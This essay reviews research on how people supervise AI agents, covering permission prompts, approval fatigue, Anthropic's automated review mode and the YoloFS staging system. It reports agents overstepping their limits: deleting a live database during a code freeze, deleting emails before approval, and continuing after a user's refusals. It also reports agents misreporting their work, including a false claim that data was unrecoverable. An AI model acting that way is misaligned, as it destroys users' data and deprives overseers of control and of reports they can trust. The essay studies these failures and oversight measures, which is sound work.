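Windows users sometimes removed software they barely knew they had, such as Java, but often kept using Windows itself while complaining about its updates. The response to the GPT-4o change seems similar to the response to Windows updates. People who valued the model protested, but few of their posts discussed alternatives, and by January 2026 most ChatGPT usage had moved to GPT-5.2. But without records of cancelled subscriptions, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many protesters stayed.

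Users who stayed kept using the replacement, so the hot stove effect should have been weaker for them than for people who block Windows updates. This may have helped opinion on Reddit recover after GPT-5.1. The recovery could also have come from changes OpenAI made in response to complaints, or from the angriest users leaving the forums.

The first half of the pattern is harder to find. Most Firefox users left the AI features alone, and Microsoft's announcements don't include the number of people who disabled Copilot. Java may have been different because it interrupted people with repeated prompts, which a translation tool or an unopened sidebar doesn't do. If so, people switch off features that bother them and ignore useless ones. Mozilla could check this by comparing how often users block features with and without pop-ups.

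## Experiments and usage data on how people approve an agent's actions

Permission prompts interrupt people more than most AI features do, because the agent stops until someone answers. How much protection a user loses by turning them off depends on how often people refuse the actions they should refuse when prompted.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people in the United States who worked outside the software industry. Each spent about 11 minutes on the study, mostly supervising a simulated assistant through a day that included a trip to the airport. The assistant took 18 actions, which the prompts described in plain language. Eleven were part of its assigned tasks, such as booking a ride, and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the person's private messages.

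One group approved or refused each action. In another, an AI model reviewed the actions, let eight run and referred the other ten to the participant. People in the third group set their own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

| | Approved each action (34 people) | Automated review (44 people) | Own rules (35 people) |
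|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach stopped | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on prompts and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules stopped the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less of it than those who approved each action, and about 15 points less than the automated review group. The second difference was no longer statistically significant once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Nearly all the necessary actions went ahead in every group.

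### Why the rules stopped so little

The 35 people in the group wrote 140 rules, of which 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". An "ask" rule only produces a prompt later, so with most rules participants put off the decision until then, and they usually approved the overreach when prompted. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, participants had approved 133, and "allow" rules let through the other 15.

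Choosing "ask" could leave private information exposed. Both of the assistant's actions in that category were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without stopping anything useful. Ten people chose "never" and 23 chose "ask". Those who chose "ask" couldn't have known what the assistant would do, so their choice was reasonable, but they then approved most of the requests to read their bank transactions and private messages.

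Some people approved actions they had earlier ruled out. Before the simulated day began, participants answered questions about similar actions, such as whether an assistant should read private messages they hadn't asked it to touch. In 56 cases in the group with rules, someone answered "never" to such a question and later got a prompt about the matching action. They approved the action in 24 of those cases.

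Approval fatigue is unlikely to explain these results, because the people who were asked to approve every action saw the most prompts yet approved the smallest share of the overreach. The groups differ partly because anyone who chose "never" for a kind of action got no prompts about it, which left more permissive people to answer the rest. But even when the count includes everything that "never" rules blocked, 60% of the overreach ran in the group with rules, compared with 40% in the group that was asked about each action.

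People may also accept more of what a system does when they have a say over it, as Dietvorst and colleagues found with forecasts. However, the three groups reported feeling about equally in control. Their answers also show that how much control people feel they have is a poor guide to how much overreach they stop.

The automated review detected all seven cases of overreach and referred them to the participants, who approved 46% of them. A check that flags every doubtful action can still provide weak protection if the person making the decision tends to approve.

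Yan's strict definition of overreach includes a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had requested but many would find helpful. More than 80% of people in every group approved the call, and doing so was not necessarily a mistake. Excluding the call, people who approved each action accepted 32% of the overreach, and the rule-writers accepted 61% of the overreach they saw, so the pattern remains. Yan also recruited extra people for the group with rules after random assignment had ended. Among the originally assigned participants, the gap was slightly larger, but only 16 of them had written rules.

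More decisive rules would still depend on software correctly working out which rule covers each action. In a separate test, Yan had a language model sort agents' tools into categories from their descriptions. A "never" rule based on the model's answers would have missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked.

### The planted command

Programmers who use coding agents see prompts that are harder to judge, because they often show a command but not its effect. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers recruited by a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it did no damage.

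Only 143 of the testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in the session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its success rate did not fall as sessions grew longer.

Auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a review by a second AI model. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reading files and editing them inside the project need no review. For most other actions, the reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't sway the decision with a persuasive justification. A quick filter flags doubtful actions, and the model reasons at more length only about those. If it blocks one, the agent looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three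 blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking for approval.

In this experiment, having a person review every command in addition to the automated check would barely have raised the share caught. Auto mode missed 116 of the commands, and the testers stopped only six of those, so the two together would have caught 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. This assumes that people would behave the same way if the check went first, but they might read more carefully if they saw only a few prompts a day.

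The testers probably had less reason to be careful than ordinary users. They worked in an environment created for the study, had no files of their own to lose, and could reasonably assume that nobody would let them destroy anything important. This may help explain why 83% of them approved the command even before they had seen many prompts, which approval fatigue can't explain. Fatigue can explain why the share who didn't approve it fell from 17% to 5%, but that drop may also be partly due to differences between people, if those who got through 50 prompts before the planted command were also the ones who clicked fastest.

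Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it benefits if people leave its agent running for longer. Its announcement doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so it is unclear how well they could tell harmful commands from harmless ones. The 89% figure is also not a good estimate of how much overreach auto mode would stop in ordinary work. In March 2026, Anthropic tested the check on 52 real cases in which its agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the check missed 17% of them. In most of the misses the company examined, the reviewing model had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. Overreach depends on what the user meant, which is often harder to judge than whether a command is destructive.

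Anthropic examined real user sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a working database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions in which people approved actions by hand and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, and Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* recommends manual approval for sensitive work, so the sessions with manual approval may have been riskier from the start.

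### Why Yan's participants caught more

Yan's participants stopped about 60% of the overreach when asked to approve each action, while Anthropic's testers stopped about 14% of the dangerous commands. The two groups had very different jobs. Yan's participants only had to supervise the assistant, and they could read in plain words that it was about to buy a lounge pass. The testers were busy with a coding task, and the prompts showed them commands.

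Overreach was also common in Yan's simulated day (seven of 18 actions), so people soon learned that they should refuse some requests. Each of Anthropic's testers saw only one planted command among what could be dozens of harmless ones, and so had little reason to expect it.

Paying attention may not be enough. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information a person needs may not be in the action they are approving. It also cites research in which supervising an agent that operates a computer's screen helped people avoid manipulative designs but narrowed their attention and added to their mental load.

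### How experienced users supervise agents

People who use an agent for their own work could be more careful than paid testers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) includes records from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which at that time asked for approval unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

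More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the work an agent does between receiving a message and stopping.

By the middle of 2026, Claude Code users were approving 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic had reported in March. But they rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. About half of the people using the command-line version in June had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules were so broad that they let the agent run almost anything. For example, a rule that permits any Python program also permits one that deletes files. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses nearly all permission checks.

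Most users had therefore kept the automation, but many had weakened the checks on it. The records don't show why. Users may have learned that the agent needed less oversight, or grown tired of the prompts.

### The case for earned trust

In its February study, Anthropic favours the first explanation, arguing that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This would explain the rise in both auto-approve and interruptions. The increase in auto-approve is also gradual, which looks more like growing trust than a sudden reaction to too many prompts.

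Some of that trust may have been deserved. Among Anthropic's employees, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If people intervened less because the agent had improved, their trust was following its performance, as it should according to the theory of calibration.

The high rejection rate for plans suggests that users still pay attention to decisions they care about. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. A user who has thought carefully about a plan may see little point in checking each command that carries it out. Without those checks, however, the user may miss overreach, when commands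 go beyond the plan.

### The case for worn-out attention

The planted-command experiment is the best evidence for fatigue because it measured whether people caught something dangerous, and they did worse after many prompts. Anthropic interprets the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click without reading. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also says that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. The broad rules fit this explanation too, since someone who had decided which commands were safe could have written narrower ones. Auto-approve played a part in 80 of the 290 reports of misused file access that Zhong and colleagues collected.

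A high approval rate is weak evidence by itself that users are inattentive. If only one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, reports that its automated check, which can't get tired, blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews. That is close to the 3% that Claude Code's users refuse, although the two figures cover different actions.

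The contrast with plans is also weaker evidence than it appears. People can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, but they seldom have such preferences about a routine command. The 39% rejection rate for plans may mostly reflect how often people disagree with the agent about what to build.

### Interruptions as a sign of oversight

The rise in interruptions is the main evidence that people on auto-approve are still watching, but it has other possible causes. A user who is asked to approve each action can stop the agent by refusing, while a user on auto-approve has to interrupt it. Suppose a new user gets five prompts in a turn and has a 3% chance of refusing each one. That user would refuse at least one prompt in about 14% of turns, in addition to interrupting 5% of them. An experienced user who sees no prompts and interrupts 9% of turns would step in less often overall.

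People's reasons for interrupting also had little to do with safety. According to Anthropic, the most common reason was to supply missing technical information or a correction, at 32%. Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the person had enough help to continue alone. Supplying information and corrections suggests that people were following the work. But the study has no count of interruptions that prevented damage, and experienced users may have attempted harder tasks that needed more correction.

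The people with 750 sessions may also have differed from the others from the start. They had all signed up after 19 September 2025, so they must have used the agent very heavily to reach that number. Anyone who lost trust in the agent after a serious early mistake would probably have left well before then, and the remaining users would be more trusting on average even if no individual had changed.

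### How to tell trust from fatigue

A company could learn more by following the same users over time. If users give an agent more freedom because its work has earned their trust, they should do so after a run of good work and take some of that freedom back after a failure. They should also be quicker to let the agent edit a draft than change a live database. If users are instead worn out by approval prompts, the number of recent prompts should predict when they switch to auto-approve, however well the agent has worked, and they should become more careful again after a break.

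Data on how long people take to answer would also help. Someone who approves an eight-line command in under a second can't have read it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording this delay along with how often reviewers edit or refuse a proposal. It also recommends occasionally planting a wrong proposal and blocking it before it takes effect. Anthropic did something similar with its paid testers. Repeating the test with volunteers in their own projects would show whether people do better when the files are theirs.

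The cleanest test would be to remove many of the harmless prompts for a random half of users. If fatigue is the problem, those users should catch more of the planted commands and be slower to turn on auto-approve. If users turn it on mainly because they have come to trust the agent, fewer prompts should make little difference.

Both explanations could apply to the same person, since on Bainbridge's account even well-earned trust can turn a user into a passive monitor.

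### When the default changed

On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Auto mode had been available as an option since March, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). The new default replaced most of the user's own checks with automated ones, including for users who had not asked for the change.

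Users who read the announcement had a week's notice. Users who had never chosen a default mode would also get a notice inside the product, and their new sessions would then start in auto mode. They could return to manual approval by pressing Shift+Tab, so the change was much easier to refuse than a forced update.

Users who had set their own default kept it, as did members of teams whose administrators had set one. Users with a different default might see one prompt asking whether to switch. Large organisations on the Enterprise plan, and developers who paid through Anthropic's API or a cloud company, stayed on the old default for the time being so that their administrators could review the change.

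These arrangements preserved the settings of people who had changed them, but not of people who were happy with the defaults. A user who liked approving each command had no reason to set manual approval as the default, because it already was. Anthropic had written in March that auto mode would arguably be a step backwards for anyone who reviewed every action carefully. Users who had made bypassing all checks their default had the most to gain from the new check, but they kept their setting unless they accepted the offer to switch.

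The change added protection for some users. Auto mode suspends permission rules broad enough to let an agent run any code, so people who had written such rules got an automated review where they had had none. The rules apply again if the user leaves auto mode.

Anthropic later extended the change. According to *Claude code 新手篇 8.5* (timwei, 2026), a beginners' guide in Chinese, an update on 25 September made the new default apply to all plans. In October, the company announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most of its Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It promised to email Enterprise customers' administrators before switching them.

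The published reactions come mostly from people who write about AI tools, and several agreed with Anthropic's reasoning. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't keep them safe. But he noted that auto mode's check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resisting attacks. Hightower (2026) called auto mode much safer than having a developer approve edits, and told readers that the agent would stop asking for approval unless they set their default first.

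Others were more concerned about how the change reached people. Vonk (2026), who had voluntarily switched to auto mode in June, observed in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* that a default differs from a personal choice because it "also applies to everyone who never thought about it". In November, Ganglani (2026) complained in *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules* that Anthropic had "quietly" made auto mode the default on every plan. The complaint does not fit the August announcement, which came with a long article and a video, but users could more easily have missed the September extension.

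The Chinese guide is by a user who had used auto mode every day without being able to explain what it blocked. One night, after an upload failed, auto mode stopped the agent from searching the computer for stored login details. The agent gave up the search and gave the user two commands to run by hand, which solved the problem. In Lee and See's terms, the user had been relying on the check because of its performance, with little idea of its process.

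None of these writers describes giving up the agent. Their posts can't show how many people went back to manual approval, and Anthropic's announcements don't include that number. It would now be more informative than the share of sessions that run without prompts. When Anthropic collected its February figures, people had to turn on auto-approve themselves, so its use was some evidence about their trust or patience. Since August, a session may run in auto mode only because the user never changed the default.

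## Interviews and incident reports on agents that go beyond the task

Approval records show how often users let an agent proceed. Users' own accounts provide some evidence of what they do after an agent has destroyed something, which the records don't cover. Most of these accounts are bug reports or interviews, and a few come from people who kept writing about the same agent for months.

### How agents damage and expose files

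Zhong and colleagues studied 290 reports covering February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults, and 85 came from social media, forums, blogs and a US government list of security flaws. The researchers left out duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They classed 158 reports as confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrations of an attack, and 83 as weaknesses that nobody had shown to cause harm.

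The figures on harm cover the first two groups and exclude reports that lacked the relevant detail. Agents overwrote files in 44% of cases, deleted them in 39% and leaked secrets such as passwords in 17%. In 42% of cases, the harm extended beyond the project folder, where the user had started the agent. For example, one agent corrupted a settings file while installing an add-on, then deleted the file along with the user's server details and login tokens.

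Where the reports give the outcome, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent. Users lost everything affected in 23% of cases and part of it in 17%. In another 29%, they recovered the files with substantial effort, for instance from backups, and in 31% they recovered them easily. Damage outside the project is probably harder to reverse, because version control doesn't cover it.

Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the cases where the timing was reported. The true share is probably lower, because people can't report damage they haven't found. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction is known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in 11% it made false statements about what had happened.

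Many of the reports fit the definition of overreach. In 76 of them, the agent pursued a different goal from the user's. For example, one agent deleted years of teaching materials that it should have archived. In another 50, the agent understood the task but did more than the user asked. One user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and the agent deleted all the project's code.

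Auto-approve played a part in 80 of the reports, or 28% of the total. Nobody knows how many similar sessions ran without prompts and caused no harm, so this share doesn't show that turning off prompts makes damage more likely. Claude Code's users turned off prompts in about a quarter of sessions in mid-2026. If users of other agents did so equally often, 28% would be close to the share expected even if prompts made no difference.

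Written instructions were also a weak check. In 56 reports the model failed to follow an explicit instruction, sometimes after acknowledging it. In 28 reports, though, the instruction was no longer in the text the model was working from. A model can read only a limited amount at once, so in a long session the harness replaces the earlier text with a shorter version, which may leave out the user's instruction. This step is called compaction. A more capable model would not solve this problem, because the instruction would still be missing from its text.

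The collection can't show how common this behaviour is. Claude Code accounts for 97 of the reports and OpenAI's Codex for 61, but those counts may only reflect how many people use each tool and where they complain. The sources probably also overrepresent people who kept using the tools. People usually file fault reports because they want the developer to fix the tool, and those who have given up on it may not bother.

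Zhong and colleagues did not record whether users kept using the agent afterwards. Some had clearly persisted through many failures. One subscriber had written a 400-line file of rules and 24 scripts that ran before the agent's actions, apparently as checks on an unreliable agent. The subscriber reported that the agent still broke the rules in five recurring ways.

### What practitioners let agents do

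Many professional users say they set limits on access to secrets and on deletion. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

| What the agent asks for | Response | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Permission only to read | More likely to grant | 98% |
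| Access within an isolated environment | More likely to grant | 82% |
| Access with clear bounds | More likely to grant | 81% |
| Deleting files | Less likely to grant | 69% |
| Something that doesn't fit the task | Less likely to grant | 67% |
| Sensitive data | Would never grant | 62% |
| Email or other personal information | Would never grant | 59% |
| Full administrator rights | Would never grant | 56% |
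| Deleting files | Would never grant | 23% |

These limits may be less firm in practice, since Yan's participants often approved actions they had earlier ruled out. Only 48% of the practitioners said they read prompts carefully, while 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

They also supervised agents in ways other than prompting. While the agent worked, 69% interrupted or redirected it when necessary. About half set limits in advance, and about half checked the result at the end. But 40% sometimes let an agent run with little monitoring, which one interviewee described as "just hope it does the right thing".

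Seventy per cent of respondents watched agents more closely when the work was important or risky, and 64% checked a request more carefully if they had not expected it. One interviewee stepped in whenever an agent claimed to have changed something but didn't show the change. But 32% of respondents paid less attention once an agent had performed reliably several times.

Users were often both confident in their agents and doubtful of them. Of the 115 respondents, 73% believed they fully understood what their agents did, yet 63% had doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed. One interviewee trusted the tool, "but that doesn't mean it does what it claims to". People like this may base their trust more on other safeguards, such as a restricted environment, than on the agent's own reports.

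All these figures are self-reported. The researchers recruited participants through professional contacts and social media, so people with strong opinions about permissions may be overrepresented.

### When an agent continues after a refusal

Three interviewees described agents that did more than they wanted. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace so it could change one project, and it changed others too. Another found that an agent with full permissions had created extra files and edited the project's introductory notes. Both agents went beyond the task without exceeding their permissions.

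The third interviewee, P12, was using Codex in a mode that was supposed to ask for permission. After P12 refused several requests, the agent eventually stopped asking but kept working. P12 believed it had found a way around the refusals, which P12 found "pretty bizarre".

An agent that continues after a refusal may have found a method that the user would accept, so it hasn't necessarily broken a rule. But the scope of a refusal can be unclear. Someone who refuses to let an agent read a password file may object only to opening that file, or may not want the agent to do anything that requires the password. P12 could not tell whether the agent's new approach respected the limit.

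The researchers argue that continuing after a refusal can be "a severe violation of trust" when the user meant to rule out the whole approach. This is their interpretation of one person's experience, but the theories of trust make it plausible. An agent that appears to override a refusal could provoke reactance and doubts about how it works. It could also leave the user with little reason to read the next request, because refusing would seem to have no effect. The researchers recommend separate ways to refuse a single action and to forbid an entire approach.

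The survey can't show how often this happens. The researchers removed its question about unexpected behaviour after a trial, because the fixed answers were too restrictive.

P12 still used agents at the time of the interview, but supervised them closely. P12 asked agents to justify deletions, preferred to delete files by hand, kept backups and read each request, which P12 found "exhausting". The episode with Codex may have encouraged these habits, but P12 also mentioned becoming more cautious after reading "horror stories" about other people's agents.

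### The Replit database

One of the best-known incidents involved Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who build software companies. In July 2025, Lemkin was "vibe coding" an app with an agent from Replit, describing the software in plain language and leaving the agent to write it. After nine days, the agent deleted the live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies, according to SaaStr.

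Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nothing in the software should change, and had given eleven warnings in capital letters. Fortune (2025) reports that when Lemkin questioned the agent, it admitted to running unauthorised commands and attributed this to panic. An agent's account of its own actions is weak evidence of what caused them.

The agent also told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data. This was false, and the team recovered it, but SaaStr says the claim nearly prevented the recovery. The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory guide described a rollback feature that covered databases, so Lemkin could have used the guide to check the agent's claim, though few people would think to do that in an emergency.

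At first Lemkin asked publicly how anyone could use such a tool for live products. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company was separating development databases from live ones. Two days after his first complaint, Lemkin posted in response to the changes: "Mega improvements - love it!" (SFist, 2025).

Replit also improved its restore function and added a mode that let users plan with the agent without it changing anything. Keeping development separate from live data is an old practice in software, so the case fits the view of Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. However, SaaStr noted that Replit's changes still did not truly enforce a code freeze.

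After the deletion, SaaStr advised businesses to use these tools for prototypes and less important apps, and it followed a version of this advice itself. SaaStr's *The brutal truth about “vibe coding” your way to production* explains that the company built a new homepage with an agent but kept its main asset, more than ten years of articles, on its old system, where the agent could not reach it.

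SaaStr's use of agents then grew quickly. By late 2025 Lemkin had built more than ten apps with Replit. People had used these apps over 750,000 times (SaaStr, 2025), and Lemkin described the agent as "part of my team". The apps still needed supervision, and SaaStr reports that Lemkin later spent up to an hour a day maintaining twelve or more of them. In 2026 the company had three employees and at least 21 agents, one of which sent marketing campaigns by itself. SaaStr (2026) recommends reviewing everything a new agent produces for its first 30 days.

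Lemkin kept using the agent, but SaaStr did not let it access the company's most valuable content. SaaStr also gave agents more work elsewhere. Lee and See's idea of functional specificity would predict this pattern, in which trust falls for one use but survives for others.

Trust may have been unusually easy to recover, though. SaaStr got its data back, and Replit fixed the most obvious fault within days. SaaStr also had commercial reasons to stay enthusiastic, since it writes about AI for software companies and hosted Replit's executives at its 2026 conference. The Stack raised the possibility that Lemkin's original posts were partly a bid for attention.

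### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to her main email account. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. TechBriefly (2026) reports that it deleted more than 200 emails. Yue could not stop it from her phone and ran to the computer where it was working.

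Yue tried the agent for weeks on a small test inbox, where it performed well, and then extended it to her main one, a decision she later called a "rookie mistake". According to Ahmed's *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (2026), the full inbox was too large for the instructions that had worked in the trial. Ahmed mentions "compaction effects", which suggests that the harness dropped the instruction to wait, as in the 28 reports that Zhong and colleagues identified.

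Testing the agent on a small inbox, with little at stake, was a sensible precaution that would have revealed many other faults. It gave Yue good evidence about how the agent handled small inboxes, but almost none about large ones. If compaction was the cause, the small inbox never produced a session long enough to trigger it, so another month of good results would have taught her nothing about the risk.

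The case also shows that interrupting an agent, as most of the surveyed practitioners did, does not always work. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) records that repeated attempts to stop the agent remotely failed. Users who plan to step in when something goes wrong need a stop control that works wherever they are.

The agent later apologised and promised not to do it again, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. If compaction had removed the original instruction, it could also remove the promise, and a broken promise is especially damaging to trust.

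These accounts of the incident cover Yue's diagnosis but not whether she then stopped using OpenClaw, limited its access or tried again with better safeguards.

Yue's post about the deleted emails had nearly 10 million views by early March. One person replied, "I'll stick to my supervised use of AI for now." At a large technology conference in Barcelona, the researcher Kate Crawford told the audience that the agent had deleted Yue's "entire inbox", when it had deleted 200 emails. People who have never had a bad experience with an agent may therefore base their caution on an exaggerated account of someone else's. Bengio and colleagues report that doubts about agents' reliability and security have become a barrier to adoption, so stories like this could affect whether people try agents at all.

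### What the cases leave open

Nick Davidov, whose family photographs an agent deleted, recommended keeping the agent away from real files. Lemkin kept SaaStr's articles away from the agent. Both responses restrict the automation without abandoning it, and neither removes a check. But people who write publicly about an incident are unusual, and Lemkin's later behaviour is visible only because SaaStr publishes so much about its agents.

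The larger sources don't follow people over time either. Zhong and colleagues analysed what happened to the files, and *Let the Agent Do It?* reports what practitioners said about their current habits. The survey by Mittal and colleagues comes closer because it included people who had experienced a failure, but it measured what they intended to do. Companies that run agents could compare users' permission settings and hours of use in the months before and after a serious loss, including users who never returned.

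### Holding changes for review

Zhong and colleagues propose making mistakes reversible so that users don't have to approve every command in advance. In their staging system, YoloFS, the agent works on what looks like the user's files while the originals stay unchanged. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, altered or deleted. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes, and the agent can't accept its own changes.

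If a command tries to read a file that the user has not yet allowed or blocked, such as a login key, YoloFS pauses the command and shows a prompt naming the file, so the user can recognise what the decision is about. The user can turn the answer into a lasting rule for that file or folder.

The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. In one, a program meant to check code for errors also deleted source files. On its own, Claude Code failed to prevent the damage in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight.

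In the remaining three tasks, the agent accepted the damage because it looked like part of the job. For example, a script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original, which the agent took to be normal. The changes were still in the staging area, so a user could have rejected them. But no person took part, so the test can't show whether a user would have done so.

The projects were also tiny, with 10 to 41 lines of code. An unexpected deletion is easy to spot in a list of three changed files, but in a large project a legitimate command can change thousands. The tests used models from early 2026, and newer ones may detect more unexpected changes.

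A second test measured interruptions on 112 routine tasks, such as copying or deleting a file. The table gives the results for Claude Code with YoloFS and for four agents without it.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Requests to the user per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| GitHub Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

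YoloFS cut Claude Code's permission requests by more than half, mainly by eliminating them for work inside the project. Requests about files outside the project fell only from 1.1 to 0.9 per task. Codex without YoloFS made as few requests overall, because it ran commands in a restricted environment and asked for permission only when a command had to run outside it.

A program played the user in this test, choosing "allow" and "don't ask again" whenever it could. The results measure how often the system interrupts people, but not how well they would decide. With fewer requests, users might pay more attention to each one, or they might approve the single review at the end without reading it.

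An experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* suggests that better information helps reviewers, but they still make many errors. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of which would have broken a restriction the user had set. Those who saw a conventional prompt approved 55% of the forbidden requests. Those who saw the restriction beside a statement of what the action would cause, given the agent's earlier actions, approved 24%. They also took about twice as long per decision (33 seconds compared with 16) and approved slightly fewer of the legitimate requests. People who saw the same facts as a plain log approved 33% of the forbidden requests, but the difference between the log and the clearer display could be due to chance.

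YoloFS also keeps the original files safe only until the user accepts the changes, after which the changes can't be undone. In about 10% of the reports that mention when the user noticed the harm, the user noticed it only later, so users would still need backups.

The present system would not have helped in the incidents described here either, because it covers files on Linux computers, while Lemkin lost a database on Replit's servers, Yue lost emails and Davidov was using a Mac. The researchers suggest that databases and online services could adopt the same principles, and Replit's improved restore function does something similar. If undo makes mistakes less damaging, it should also make users more willing to keep using an agent after one.

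Of the harmful cases that Zhong and colleagues examined, 83% involved overwriting or deletion, which a staging area could in principle reverse. The other 17% were leaks, which restoring files can't undo. If an agent sends a password to an attacker, the user can change it after discovering the leak, but can't take back whatever the attacker copied in the meantime. Protection against leaks therefore depends on the user refusing access beforehand, and Yan's participants often granted it.
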